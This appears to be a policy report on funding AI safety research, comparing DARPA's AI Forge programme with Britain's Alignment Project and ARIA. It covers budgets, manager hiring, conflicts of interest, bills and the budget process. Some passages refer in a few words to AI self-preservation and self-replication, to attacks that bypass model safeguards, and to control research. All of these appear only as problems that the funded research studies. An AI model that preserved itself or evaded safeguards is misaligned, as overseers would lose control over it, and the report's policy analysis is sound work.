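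The budget below assumes pay typical of a large research university, with benefits adding 30% to the salaries of professors and postdocs. Universities usually charge overhead as a percentage of most direct costs, but not tuition.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher, 20% of the year | 20% of $250,000, plus benefits | $65,000 |
| Four postdocs | 4 × $90,000, plus benefits | $468,000 |
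| Six doctoral students' stipends | 6 × $45,000 | $270,000 |
| Travel | | $30,000 |
| Overhead | 55% of the $833,000 above | $458,150 |
| Tuition | 6 × $30,000 | $180,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,471,150** |

If each student counts as half a researcher, because students also take courses and teach, the project buys 0.2 + 4 + 3 = 7.2 researcher-years, at about $204,000 each. At that price, DARPA's original range would have bought about four to fifteen researcher-years. The upper end would have been hard to use well, because a professor would need about eight postdocs and twelve students ready to start together. If AI Forge spent its entire $40 million on projects like this one, it would buy roughly 190 researcher-years.

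Overhead makes a large difference to how much research the money buys. In 2025 the Defense Department tried to limit it to 15% for universities, but a federal court blocked the change. At 15%, $1.5 million would buy about nine and a half researcher-years instead of a little over seven, but the university would have to find other money for buildings, accounting and the staff who handle security forms.

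If the four postdocs start three months late, the project loses one researcher-year, or 14% of the total. It can use the unspent salaries to make up that time only if the government extends the project.

At these prices, a MURI award of $7.5 million over five years would pay for about 35 researcher-years if costs rise by 3% a year, but several universities usually share the money. Ventsias (2026) describes a MURI award for combining machine learning with logical reasoning, in which Rutgers leads a team from five universities. The University of Maryland's share is up to $1.4 million over the five years, or $280,000 a year. On the same assumptions, that would pay for two doctoral students and about a sixth of a professor's time.

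An AI Forge team can spend slightly more in one year than Maryland will get in five. A large one-year budget suits work that people can do in parallel, such as attacking a defence in twenty different ways. It is less useful when each experiment depends on the previous result, because adding postdocs doesn't make the first experiment finish sooner. Two students working for five years could check whether an explanation of one model still holds for its successors, which a twelve-month team can't do.

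The six AI Forge students will need new funding when the year ends, long before most of them finish their doctorates. Grants often take six months or more to secure, so the lead researcher would have to start applying halfway through the project, with few results to show. If the students' next papers are on other topics, AI Forge will have hired them for a year without adding them to the field.

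## Choosing who manages the programme

An ARPA-style programme depends on its manager as much as on the research teams it funds. In an ordinary DARPA programme, one official chooses the problem, picks the teams, redirects the work and stops projects that are failing. In AI Forge, a DARPA manager shares these powers with a council of agencies and a nonprofit. A government planning a similar programme has to decide whether one manager will hold these powers or share them before it hires anyone.

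### What the job requires

DARPA expects managers to come up with the ideas for their programmes. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, candidates apply with a proposal for a new programme that answers Heilmeier's questions, so the agency can judge the person and the idea together. Once hired, managers define the challenges and milestones and work closely with the teams, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*.

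Even at DARPA, a manager needs approval to start a programme. The Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) describes a pitch to a "Tech Council" of the agency's leaders and office heads. The manager presents for thirty minutes and answers questions for another thirty. The council does not write the programme itself, but either approves it or sends the manager back to rework it.

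The later decisions take more technical knowledge than the pitch does. Suppose a team reports after six months that it has found the features behind 75% of a model's refusals. The manager has to ask whether a simple linear probe would do as well, whether an equally large change to unrelated features has the same effect, and whether the unexplained 25% includes the dangerous cases. A manager who doesn't know to ask these questions may pay for another phase of a method that adds nothing, or may stop a team whose method failed on a small model for reasons that would not apply to a larger one.

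Many of the people who could quickly answer such questions work for a few frontier AI companies. Some work at universities, and very few work in government.

### Hiring powers and pay

Congress has given DARPA unusual freedom to hire. The U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts* lets DARPA's director fill up to 140 posts without the normal civil-service procedures, at up to 150% of the vice president's total annual compensation. That ceiling is roughly $435,000, based on the vice president's official salary of about $290,000. Until December 2024, DARPA could pay more than the vice president's salary for only five posts. DARPA can also add bonuses, but only up to the vice president's salary in total.

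For comparison, DARPA's *Management and Program Analyst Job in Arlington, VA* (2025) advertised an ordinary post in the top grade of the general federal pay scale at $167,603 to $195,200. DARPA does not appear to publish its programme managers' pay, and its recruitment page describes it only as "competitive compensation".

Frontier AI companies pay considerably more. In 2025 Anthropic advertised interpretability research jobs at roughly $315,000 to $560,000 a year. That December, OpenAI offered $555,000 for a head of preparedness to plan for severe risks from its models. Both companies also give staff shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Pay may have risen since then.

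A safety researcher who earns $500,000 a year in salary and another $500,000 in shares would give up about $2.3 million over four years at DARPA, even if it paid the most the law allows. A professor on $250,000 might get a pay rise. DARPA's pay is good enough to attract academics and government scientists, but company researchers need other reasons to take the job, such as the chance to direct millions of dollars towards a problem their employer neglects.

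DARPA can also borrow a professor from a university under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The university usually keeps paying the salary and DARPA reimburses it. The 2025 job notice also lists a programme for private-sector staff and a fellowship. But managers must be US citizens, hold a security clearance and work in Arlington, Virginia, which rules out many of the best people in the field. Miyazono's plan for a Silicon Valley branch would remove only the Arlington requirement.

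### Length of term

DARPA now offers managers two-year terms, which may be extended to four years. The hiring law allows four years plus up to two more. DARPA's 2009 recruitment page, *Join Us*, gave the usual term as four to six years. Managers serve three to four years on average, according to SynBioBeta's *Program Manager*, an advertisement for one such post.

Short terms suit AI research because a manager's knowledge goes out of date quickly, but they are awkward for a programme that starts slowly. According to his DARPA biography, Marge joined the agency in January 2023, so he will reach four years in January 2027. If no AI Forge project had begun by late November 2026, he would reach four years at least ten months before the first team demonstrates its results. DARPA does not appear to have announced whether he will stay. If it hired him under the expert-hiring law, it could keep him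 until January 2029.

Marge came from the Army Research Laboratory, where he led work on talking to autonomous systems in ordinary language, and his research interests include conversational AI. This background prepares him well for challenges about how operators understand and direct AI agents, but less directly for causal interpretability or poisoned training data, so he probably needs strong advisers in those fields. His biography also lists seven other programmes, although some may have finished.

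### How AI Forge divides the job

| Decision | Ordinary DARPA programme | AI Forge | NSF grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | The manager, with the leadership's approval | DARPA, with NSF and CAISI, from a list that companies and agencies agreed | The researcher |
| The teams | The manager recommends them after government reviewers have assessed the proposals | The Governing Council, in two rounds | A programme officer recommends them after outside reviews |
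| Changes of course | The manager | No published rule | Mostly the researcher |
| Stopping | The manager, by declining the next phase | Projects end after twelve months | Rare before the grant ends |

Marge manages the programme, but Riverside Research handles the calls and subcontracts, and the Governing Council chooses the projects, which would ordinarily be a manager's main power. Marge lists "project selection" and "approve project ventures" separately in his slides, so DARPA or NSF may also have to confirm the council's choices. The agencies do not appear to have published who sits on the council or how it votes.

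This arrangement has advantages. The forum's sponsors include the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and an official who helped choose a project has a reason to try the result. Many ARPA-style programmes fail at getting their results tried. NSF brings contacts at universities that have never worked with DARPA. A council also outlasts any one manager, which matters if Marge leaves before the first demonstrations, and it can notice mistakes that one person would miss.

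The voting rule affects how much risk the council can take. Suppose all thirteen sponsors vote, and each has a 10% chance of disliking an unusual proposal. If any member can block a project, the proposal has a 25% chance of passing. If a majority decides, it will almost always pass. A council that works by consensus will therefore tend to fund uncontroversial projects.

Dividing management between organisations slows a programme most after the award. In an ordinary programme, a manager who learns in March that an approach has failed can move the money in April. In AI Forge, the same change may need agreement from both Riverside Research, which holds the subcontracts, and the council, which chose the project.

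Accountability is also harder to establish than in an ordinary programme, where the director would know whom to ask. If a third of the projects turn out to duplicate work that companies have already published, Marge could blame the council, the council could blame the challenge list, and DARPA could point out that eight companies agreed the list.

DARPA could keep most of the advantages by having the council shortlist projects. The council would say which problems matter to its agencies and rule out projects that none of them could use. One named manager would then choose the teams, move money between them, stop the weak ones and write down the reasons for these decisions.

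### Peer review or one person's choice

The council reviews each abstract and hears pitches from the teams it shortlists. Before the forum's rules were public, Almeida (2026) predicted in *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* that it would replace NSF's review of each project with advance vetting of universities. That prediction, written for a company that sells grant-writing software, was largely wrong. However, the council's members are government sponsors, whereas NSF usually asks at least three outside scientists to assess a proposal and sends their comments to the applicant. GovSignals describes a technical review in AI Forge without identifying the reviewers, and its published steps include notices to unsuccessful teams but no written comments.

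Peer review contains useful information. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that those with better review scores tended to produce more publications and citations. They studied only funded projects, so their results cannot show what reviewers missed among the projects they rejected.

Critics say that reviewers tend to mark down unusual ideas. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that ARPA-E's programme directors, who are free to depart from reviewers' scores, favoured proposals on which the reviewers disagreed. An average score hides that disagreement. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 average 3.8, while five scores of 4 average 4, so a panel that ranked by average would fund the second proposal even though three of the five reviewers scored the first one higher.

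Independent reviewers are hard to find in interpretability because the field is so small that many qualified people work for frontier AI companies or have published with the applicants. NSF's reviews also typically take about half a year, as long as a whole AI Forge cycle.

A manager's choice therefore suits AI Forge's short, risky projects better than a vote or an average score, as long as somebody checks it. For example, programme directors at ARIA, Britain's counterpart to DARPA, make the final recommendations with the whole set of projects in mind but have to justify their choices internally, according to its *Project review and selection process* (2024).

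### Conflicts of interest

The people best qualified to manage this research often own shares in a frontier AI company, and many will want a job at one when their term ends. US law deals with this in several ways:

- **Financial interests.** It is a crime for officials to take part in a specific matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or a company with which they are negotiating a job. The main exemption for small shareholdings covers only publicly traded shares.
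- **Former employers.** Officials should normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for one year, or two if it gave them an unusual payment for leaving.
- **Outside pay.** Nobody but the government may pay an official for doing government work, with exceptions for arrangements such as loans from universities. A philanthropic funder could not simply top up a manager's salary.
- **Later jobs.** Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a contract they handled. Someone who managed a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for a year.

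These rules work well when the manager's old employer applies for money. If a professor on loan from one of the forum's 129 universities manages AI Forge, they have to avoid that university's single abstract and any others on which its staff are co-leads. Another manager can easily handle those few.

The rules work less well for a manager from a frontier AI company. The company would not apply for an AI Forge award, but a project might reveal a serious weakness in its model, or in a rival's. Lawyers could disagree about whether such a finding affects the company's value directly enough for the criminal law to apply. A cautious manager would stay out of every project that used the company's models, which could be half the programme. Selling any shares in the company before starting would be simpler, though shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell. The ban on later jobs wouldn't stop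 the manager from returning to the company if it had only supplied model credits.

Recusal does not remove every problem. Regina Dugan, DARPA's director from 2009 to 2012, kept a financial stake in a family company that held DARPA contracts. She stayed out of decisions about those contracts, but the Pentagon's inspector general later found that she had improperly promoted the company's work to other officials.

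A manager's past ties to AI safety funders can also cause concern. In 2023 Politico reported that fellows paid through a nonprofit with money from Open Philanthropy were working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said this gave one funder's view of AI risk too much influence, while defenders said it supplied expertise that government could not afford. The same argument could arise over a manager who had spent years on that funder's grants. Financial rules do not cover a manager's belief that a particular method is the right one. Because the field is small, almost every good candidate has taught, worked with or competed against the applicants, so disclosure and a second opinion are more realistic than excluding everyone with such ties.

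AI Forge also has a conflict of interest regardless of who manages it. DARPA will let company representatives see the universities' June responses for "technical review and program development". A representative could learn which groups were looking for faults in the company's own products, and might advise DARPA against that line of research. ARIA's *Opportunity seed project review and selection process* (2024) sets stricter rules. ARIA's leadership confirms that every reviewer is free of conflicts, the reviewers work at arm's length from the programme director, and a director with a conflict cannot see the proposal. DARPA could apply the same rules to company advisers and members of the council.

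### Staff losses and turnover in 2025 and 2026

The office that runs AI Forge changed directors while the programme was taking shape. Patrick Lincoln took over in October 2025, according to DARPA's *Patrick Lincoln*, after Kathleen Fisher left and went on to lead ARIA. Lincoln came from SRI, a research institute that has worked for DARPA for decades, so he would normally have had to avoid matters involving SRI for his first year.

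In May 2026, the office went back to its older name, the Information Processing Techniques Office. Officials said they wanted to widen DARPA's research, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026). DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* lists reducing "risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests" among the office's current aims. The Defense Department froze most civilian hiring in early 2025, but DARPA does not appear to have published how many of the office's posts are vacant.

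NSF's losses are clearer. It dismissed 168 employees in February 2025 and reinstated about half of them within weeks. Its director resigned in April. In May it planned to abolish its 37 divisions and to cut the number of scientists on temporary assignment, many on loan from universities, from 368 to 70. Those scientists bring recent knowledge of their fields, so losing them would make it harder for NSF to judge interpretability proposals or to question DARPA's choices. NSF is formally co-lead of AI Forge, but without specialists it would mostly agree with DARPA.

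### Signs of weak management

The clearest sign of a timid manager or council is that every project succeeds. If AI Forge funds 26 projects and each has an 80% chance of meeting its aims, there is about a 0.3% chance that all 26 will. If all 26 report success, either the aims were too easy or somebody rewrote them along the way.

A second sign is that nobody ever stops a project early. AI Forge's published steps include no test between the award and the final demonstration. A manager could add one after four months. If three out of ten projects had clearly failed by then, stopping them would free as much as $3 million, enough for two new ones. The actual saving would be smaller, because universities would already have promised students a year's pay.

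Challenge lists written by committee are harder to recognise, because a good list also needs advice from many people. DARPA's first list gave five challenges to each field, which looks more like an attempt to be fair than a judgement about what matters most. DARPA also set no numerical targets and no test for whether a challenge had been met, although Heilmeier's questions require such a test. The second list is shorter and less even, which may reflect firmer control. If the third list grows again to give each sponsor its own subject, the council is probably writing it.

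## Securing money and legal authority

AI Forge began without its own law or budget line, so it depends on money that DARPA's leaders could spend on something else. To get lasting support, a manager has to take the programme through the steps by which the US government turns a plan into an award.

### From a plan to an award

1. **Request.** Agencies draft their budgets, the White House budget office revises them, and the president sends them to Congress for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October.
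2. **Authorisation.** Congress passes a law that allows an agency to run a programme, and often sets a ceiling on what it may spend.
3. **Appropriation.** Congress passes a separate law that provides the money.
4. **Apportionment.** The budget office releases the money to the agency, sometimes with conditions.
5. **Award.** The agency signs a contract, grant or other agreement, which commits the money.

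Congress can provide far less money than it authorises. It authorised $17.8 billion for NSF for 2026, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). It then provided $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), an association of biomedical engineers.

The steps also run late. President Trump signed the 2026 defence appropriation on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide* records the budget office's release of the money. The account that includes DARPA received $35 billion, which agencies can commit until 30 September 2027, so AI Forge can still use 2026 money for its first awards despite its slow start.

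A new budget line takes much longer. A manager with an idea in November 2026 has almost certainly missed the 2028 request, which is due early in 2027. The 2029 request would provide money in October 2028 at the earliest. DARPA avoided this wait with AI Forge. The administration had sent Congress its 2026 defence request before it published the Action Plan, so DARPA probably launched the programme with money from broad existing lines.

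### What the agencies asked for in 2027

The DARPA and Army figures below come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists every research line in the defence budget. NSF's 2025 total comes from George Mason University.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 4,409 | 4,789 | 5,039 |
| NSF | 9,060 | 8,750 | 4,863 |
| NSF funding for AI | 965 | Not set by April 2026 | 655 |
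| Army lines named for AI and machine learning | 52 | 68 | 0 |
| Army University Research Initiatives | 75 | 105 | 63 |

AI Forge does not appear in the DARPA list, which divides the agency's 2027 money among nine broad lines with names such as "Emerging Opportunities" and "Warfighting Performance". Until 2025 DARPA had a line for information and communications technology, but has since reorganised its budget. Any figure for AI Forge would be in DARPA's separate justification book, which describes individual programmes.

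The only public total for AI Forge is therefore still the $40 million in NSF's agreement with the Defense Department, so the programme's annual cost has to be estimated. In June, DARPA expected to make "several" awards. If that means three to ten projects for each six-monthly call, and each costs the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million, the projects would cost $9–30 million a year. The $40 million would then last between 16 months and four and a half years, and less once Riverside Research and the cloud services are paid for. Even $30 million a year would be only 0.6% of DARPA's 2027 request.

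DARPA's request is 5% above its 2026 total, but $467 million of that total was one-off money from a 2025 budget law, so Congress would have to raise DARPA's ordinary appropriation by about 17% to grant the request in full. Other defence money for university research may shrink. The Army requested nothing for its three AI budget lines, although it may have moved the work elsewhere, and it cut by 40% the line that helps pay for its MURI awards.

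NSF's position is much weaker. Its 2027 request includes $900 million to build an Antarctic ship, which would leave $3.96 billion for everything else, less than half of its 2026 budget. Planned AI funding is about a third lower than in 2025. NSF lists "interpretability, control and robustness" among a dozen subjects it will support but sets no amount for them. It plans to direct new money for its AI institutes towards AI for science and the overlap between AI and quantum research. Scientific American reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion from NSF and other agencies on AI in science. AI Forge's work on checking AI-made science might benefit, but its other work would have to compete with AI in science for money.

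In NSF's request, the directorate that co-leads AI Forge plans "Tech Labs", in which full-time teams would work on hard engineering problems and receive money as they reach milestones. This is closer to an ARPA-style programme than NSF's usual grants are, and it could fund a successful AI Forge team after its twelve months end.

### What Congress has done with the requests

Congress does not appear to have settled either agency's 2027 budget. Committees have held hearings, including the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) in May and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) in July. Defense Daily reported that Senate Republicans had written a 2027 defence spending bill and that the White House had asked for exemptions in the next stopgap bill.

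A stopgap spending bill usually holds agencies to the previous year's spending rate and stops the Defense Department from starting new programmes. The exemptions Defense Daily listed were for munitions, a battleship and missile defence. AI Forge began in 2026, so DARPA can probably continue it, but a programme due to start in October 2026 would have to wait.

Congress is unlikely to halve NSF's budget. The administration asked for nearly the same cut in 2026 and Congress rejected it, according to George Mason University. But NSF had already made 21% fewer grants in 2025. Even a proposed cut that Congress later rejects makes planning difficult, because officials may delay awards until they know how much money they have.

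### The bills

Several bills would authorise or fund this research. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

**The Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act (S. 3336)** is the only bill covered here that was written specifically for interpretability and robustness. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 3 December 2025. Hassan argued in her office's *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security* that AI systems should be secure and make reliable decisions. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to begin at least one prize competition in each field within 270 days of becoming law, and to report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first competition.

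The robustness prize would go to a capable model that can withstand attack in at least one high-risk use, a condition that can be tested. For interpretability, the department would consider how far an entry advances general principles, its practical value, and how likely it is to lead to standards, and judges could easily disagree about all three. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) requires the department to consult NIST and NSF but does not mention DARPA, which has far more experience with this research.

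The bill authorises $10 million for 2026 to 2030, or $2 million a year for two competitions and their administration. DARPA paid the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge twice that annual amount. The bill also has a drafting error. It provides the money "to carry out this section", but the prizes are in other sections. A committee would normally correct this, but none appears to have taken the bill up. AIP's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's introduction, and PolicySoup's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* still listed it as in committee in September 2026.

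The AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) would have created a centre to evaluate AI systems and research their robustness, resilience and safety. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University endorsed it. The House science committee approved it on 11 September 2024, according to the committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which gives no cost. The bill expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

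Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) in the House in 2026. It does not appear to have passed either chamber. According to MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, it would establish CAISI in law with $10 million. That is about what the centre receives now, so the bill would make the centre harder to abolish but no bigger. It would also make the National AI Research Resource permanent, which would help university teams that need computing power. Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* lists AI prize competitions and NIST research on best practices in AI development among the bill's contents.

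The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is much more ambitious. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led a bipartisan group that presented the 269-page text in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the bill had been introduced, but Trahan's office published it as a discussion draft, so it may not have been formally introduced in the House. It would give CAISI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, which is more than the $84 million that Weinbaum and Tellis thought the centre needed for all its tasks.

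NIST and the Energy Department would also set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and companies. Staff there would evaluate models' abilities and weaknesses and run a public hackathon. AI Forge teams would benefit if universities could use the testbeds. The bill would also create demand for the research by requiring AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire auditors licensed through CAISI, who would need auditing methods. Democrats and many advocacy groups oppose the bill's override of state AI laws, and some Republicans object to its regulation. Opposition to these other provisions could prevent the research provisions from becoming law.

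**The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act**, from Democratic Representative Brad Sherman, would authorise federal research grants and a NIST programme to detect and prevent self-awareness, self-preservation, self-replication and independent goals in AI systems. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a document from Sherman's office, gives no bill number or budget, although Sherman writes of spending "a few million". He is wrong that almost nobody studies these risks, since companies, nonprofit laboratories and AI Forge all do. His bill is still the closest of these to control as safety researchers use the term. NIST could test whether a model copies itself to another computer, but researchers have no accepted test for self-awareness.

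**The AI Grand Challenges Act**, which Senator Cory Booker and others reintroduced in 2026, would direct NSF to run prize competitions worth at least $1 million each. The subjects range from health to national security, so interpretability would compete with many others. According to FedScoop, the 2024 House version specifically included explainability and would have raised the prize money from other agencies, companies, charities and state governments. If the new version is funded the same way, an interpretability prize would need a sponsor.

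Congress has also used the annual defence authorisation act, which usually passes. The 2026 act ordered the Defense Department to set up a team to assess AI models and a task force on AI sandboxes, either of which might use AI Forge's results. Neither provision funds the research. No law appears to name AI Forge or require DARPA to continue it.

### Prizes or contracts

Most of these bills would fund research through prizes, whereas AI Forge pays for the work itself. The choice depends on who should bear the cost of failed research, though sponsors of the Grand Challenges bill call prizes "proven tools" in the Office of Sen. Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*.

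Suppose the government wants a new defence against attacks on AI agents. Each attempt costs a team $500,000 and has a 30% chance of success. Four contracts would cost $2 million, with a 76% chance that at least one team succeeds. If the government offered a $2 million prize instead, each of four teams would win about $380,000 on average, less than its costs. With two teams, each would win $510,000 on average. If teams cared only about the money, two would therefore enter, and the chance of success would fall to 51%.

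The prize still costs less per success, because the government pays nothing if both teams fail, but contracts make success more likely. Some teams would also enter for the publicity or the chance of later work, which makes prizes look better than in this example.

A contract also lets the government learn more from failed projects. A programme manager can require a failed team to explain what went wrong and share its data, while a losing competitor need not do either. This matters for interpretability, where learning that a popular method fails on larger models could save other teams a year.

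Prizes can be combined with upfront funding. DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part in its AI Cyber Challenge, so they could compete without risking their own money. The Hassan–Banks bill would allow several phases but does not provide enough money for many such payments.

Under US law, an agency may not announce a prize until it has the whole amount or a private sponsor's written promise of it. Under S. 3336 the 270 days would start when the bill became law, even if Congress had not yet appropriated any money. Homeland Security could then be legally required to hold a competition that it could not legally announce. Once Congress provides it, prize money does not expire at the end of a fiscal year as contract money does, so an agency can wait for a winner.

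### How a programme without a law can end

The Action Plan is not an order, so AI Forge could end without anyone revoking the plan. DARPA's director could stop issuing calls, and because each project lasts a year, the programme would then close within about twelve months with no awards cancelled. A new president could also change priorities, as Trump did on his first day in office in 2025 when he revoked President Biden's main order on AI.

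Congress could end the programme unintentionally by cutting one of DARPA's broad budget lines. DARPA would then decide what to drop, and a forum with few results after its first year would be an easy choice. NSF might withdraw if its budget fell sharply.

The president can sometimes cancel money that Congress has provided. In 2025, Trump cancelled $234 million that Congress had given NSF for large research facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress had labelled it emergency funding, but Trump decided that it was not for an emergency. Ordinary appropriations have stronger protection, so managers should avoid relying on emergency money.

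A statute would make it harder to close a programme quietly, particularly if it required annual reports to Congress, but it would not guarantee money. A sentence in the committee report that accompanies an appropriations bill is easier to get. These reports can name a programme and an amount, and agencies usually follow them, although most are not legally binding. If AI Forge appears in neither DARPA's budget justification book for 2028 nor the committee reports that follow, it will depend on its managers' goodwill.

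The White House's newer initiatives do not fill this gap. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these reported commitments involves paying for outside research or giving universities access to models.

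The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead in October, does not appear to have a research budget either. It could draw money and staff away from AI Forge if the White House preferred quick checks on current models to research that might take years.

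## How Britain and other countries arrange the same research

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a civil body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and, unlike CAISI, also pays outside researchers. It leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. Britain also has an ARPA-style agency outside defence, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a separate programme on mathematical guarantees.

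### The Alignment Project

The institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. New partners added £12 million before it announced its first awards in early 2026. The total of £27 million included £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At $1.33 to the pound, the total is about $36 million, close to AI Forge's $40 million. The fund supported 60 projects, with an average of about £450,000 each. That is more than twice as many projects as AI Forge could fund at its first cycle's maximum price.

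The partners include public bodies in Canada and Australia, AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and investors. ARIA and Britain's main research funder, UK Research and Innovation, also contribute. Universities and non-profits typically receive grants, while companies may be offered venture capital in exchange for shares.

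Grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project range from £50,000 to £1 million. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects but only 4 to 6 months for those the institute funds directly. The shorter period is probably because the institute planned to choose the projects in November and the British government's financial year ends on 31 March. Six months is barely enough time to recruit a postdoc, let alone finish a study. The institute told worried applicants that they could include recruitment time in their schedules.

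Grantees can ask for computing as well as cash. The UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits at the launch, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers credits for using companies' models. Neither offer includes a frontier model's weights, although two of the companies that hold such weights are partners. A British team studying a model's internals therefore has much the same problem getting frontier weights as an AI Forge team.

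### What the fund pays for

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. The first is control in the narrow sense and the second is alignment. DARPA puts both under one heading, so the British wording makes it easier to match each project to a suitable test.

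The institute organised its agenda by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that an economist or a psychologist could find a relevant problem. Interpretability is one heading among many. In a post on the forum LessWrong, The Alignment Project explained that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Three of the funded projects show how far this goes from DARPA's list:

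- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system with two parts, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. The system also tracks how trustworthy its web data are.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One question is how designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
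- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

All three are further from practical use than most of AI Forge's challenges. A defence sponsor that wanted a tool operators could use within a year would probably have rejected the second. The British choice makes sense if current methods will not work on more capable systems, as the institute believes. But officials may wait years to learn whether any of the theory applies to a real model.

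The institute's smaller schemes focus more on robustness. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work that includes protecting AI systems from attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. An earlier scheme funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems that society depends on, such as hospitals and energy grids.

### How the institute chose 60 projects from 800

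Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project first sent a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem and 500 on the results they expected to deliver. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute shortlisted 101.

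Each shortlisted team then worked for three or four weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped improve the plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals. The sponsors could not sit on the panel, because people tend to favour proposals they have helped to write.

About one applicant in thirteen won an award, but nearly three in five of the shortlisted teams did, so most rejections came at the short-form stage. The institute had planned to finish that stage within a week of the deadline. If it kept to the plan and twenty people shared the reading, each had to judge eight proposals a day. Reviewers working at that pace may rely on applicants' reputations, especially since applicants must list their five most relevant publications or products on the form. A planner could check for this by giving a sample of rejected forms, with the names removed,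 to a second group of reviewers.

The companies' role is a more serious concern. Each partner may score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI or Anthropic could decline to fund research likely to expose faults in its own models. Other partners could still fund such a project, which limits the damage. The risk would be easier to judge if the institute published which partner paid for which project. Outsiders could then see whether companies ever fund teams studying their own products, and question it if they don't.

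The institute also tests models for the government, so it could end up judging a method it had funded. CAISI would face the same conflict if it had research funds. The conflict matters less for mathematical theory, which other academics can check, than for a monitoring tool that the institute might recommend to developers.

### Results so far

It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its findings. If the projects started on schedule in December 2025, the longest will run until late 2027. In August 2026 the fund's overview page listed the number of awards but no results, although individual teams may have published papers.

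The institute had promised another round for summer 2026. By August it said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason on the page. Researchers who had prepared for the second round lost that work, and first-round teams whose grants end in 2026 cannot count on the fund for more money. AI Forge has published a cycle of regular calls but had not announced an award by late November.

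### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

ARIA, like DARPA, lets its programme directors stop work that is not succeeding. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could run things such as energy networks and clinical trials with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that frontier AI advanced faster than expected, and that events disproved an assumption that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to award £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning research. It then moved the practical work to cybersecurity and published a revised plan in May 2026. The two remaining strands are open-source tools that let groups of AI agents produce software with machine-checked proofs, and projects that use such proofs to secure critical software.

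The cybersecurity strand has a £20 million call for three to six teams, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system they verify. The first call closed on 1 July. ARIA then began taking proposals continuously, with a cut-off on 31 October according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, but had not yet named the winners of the first call.

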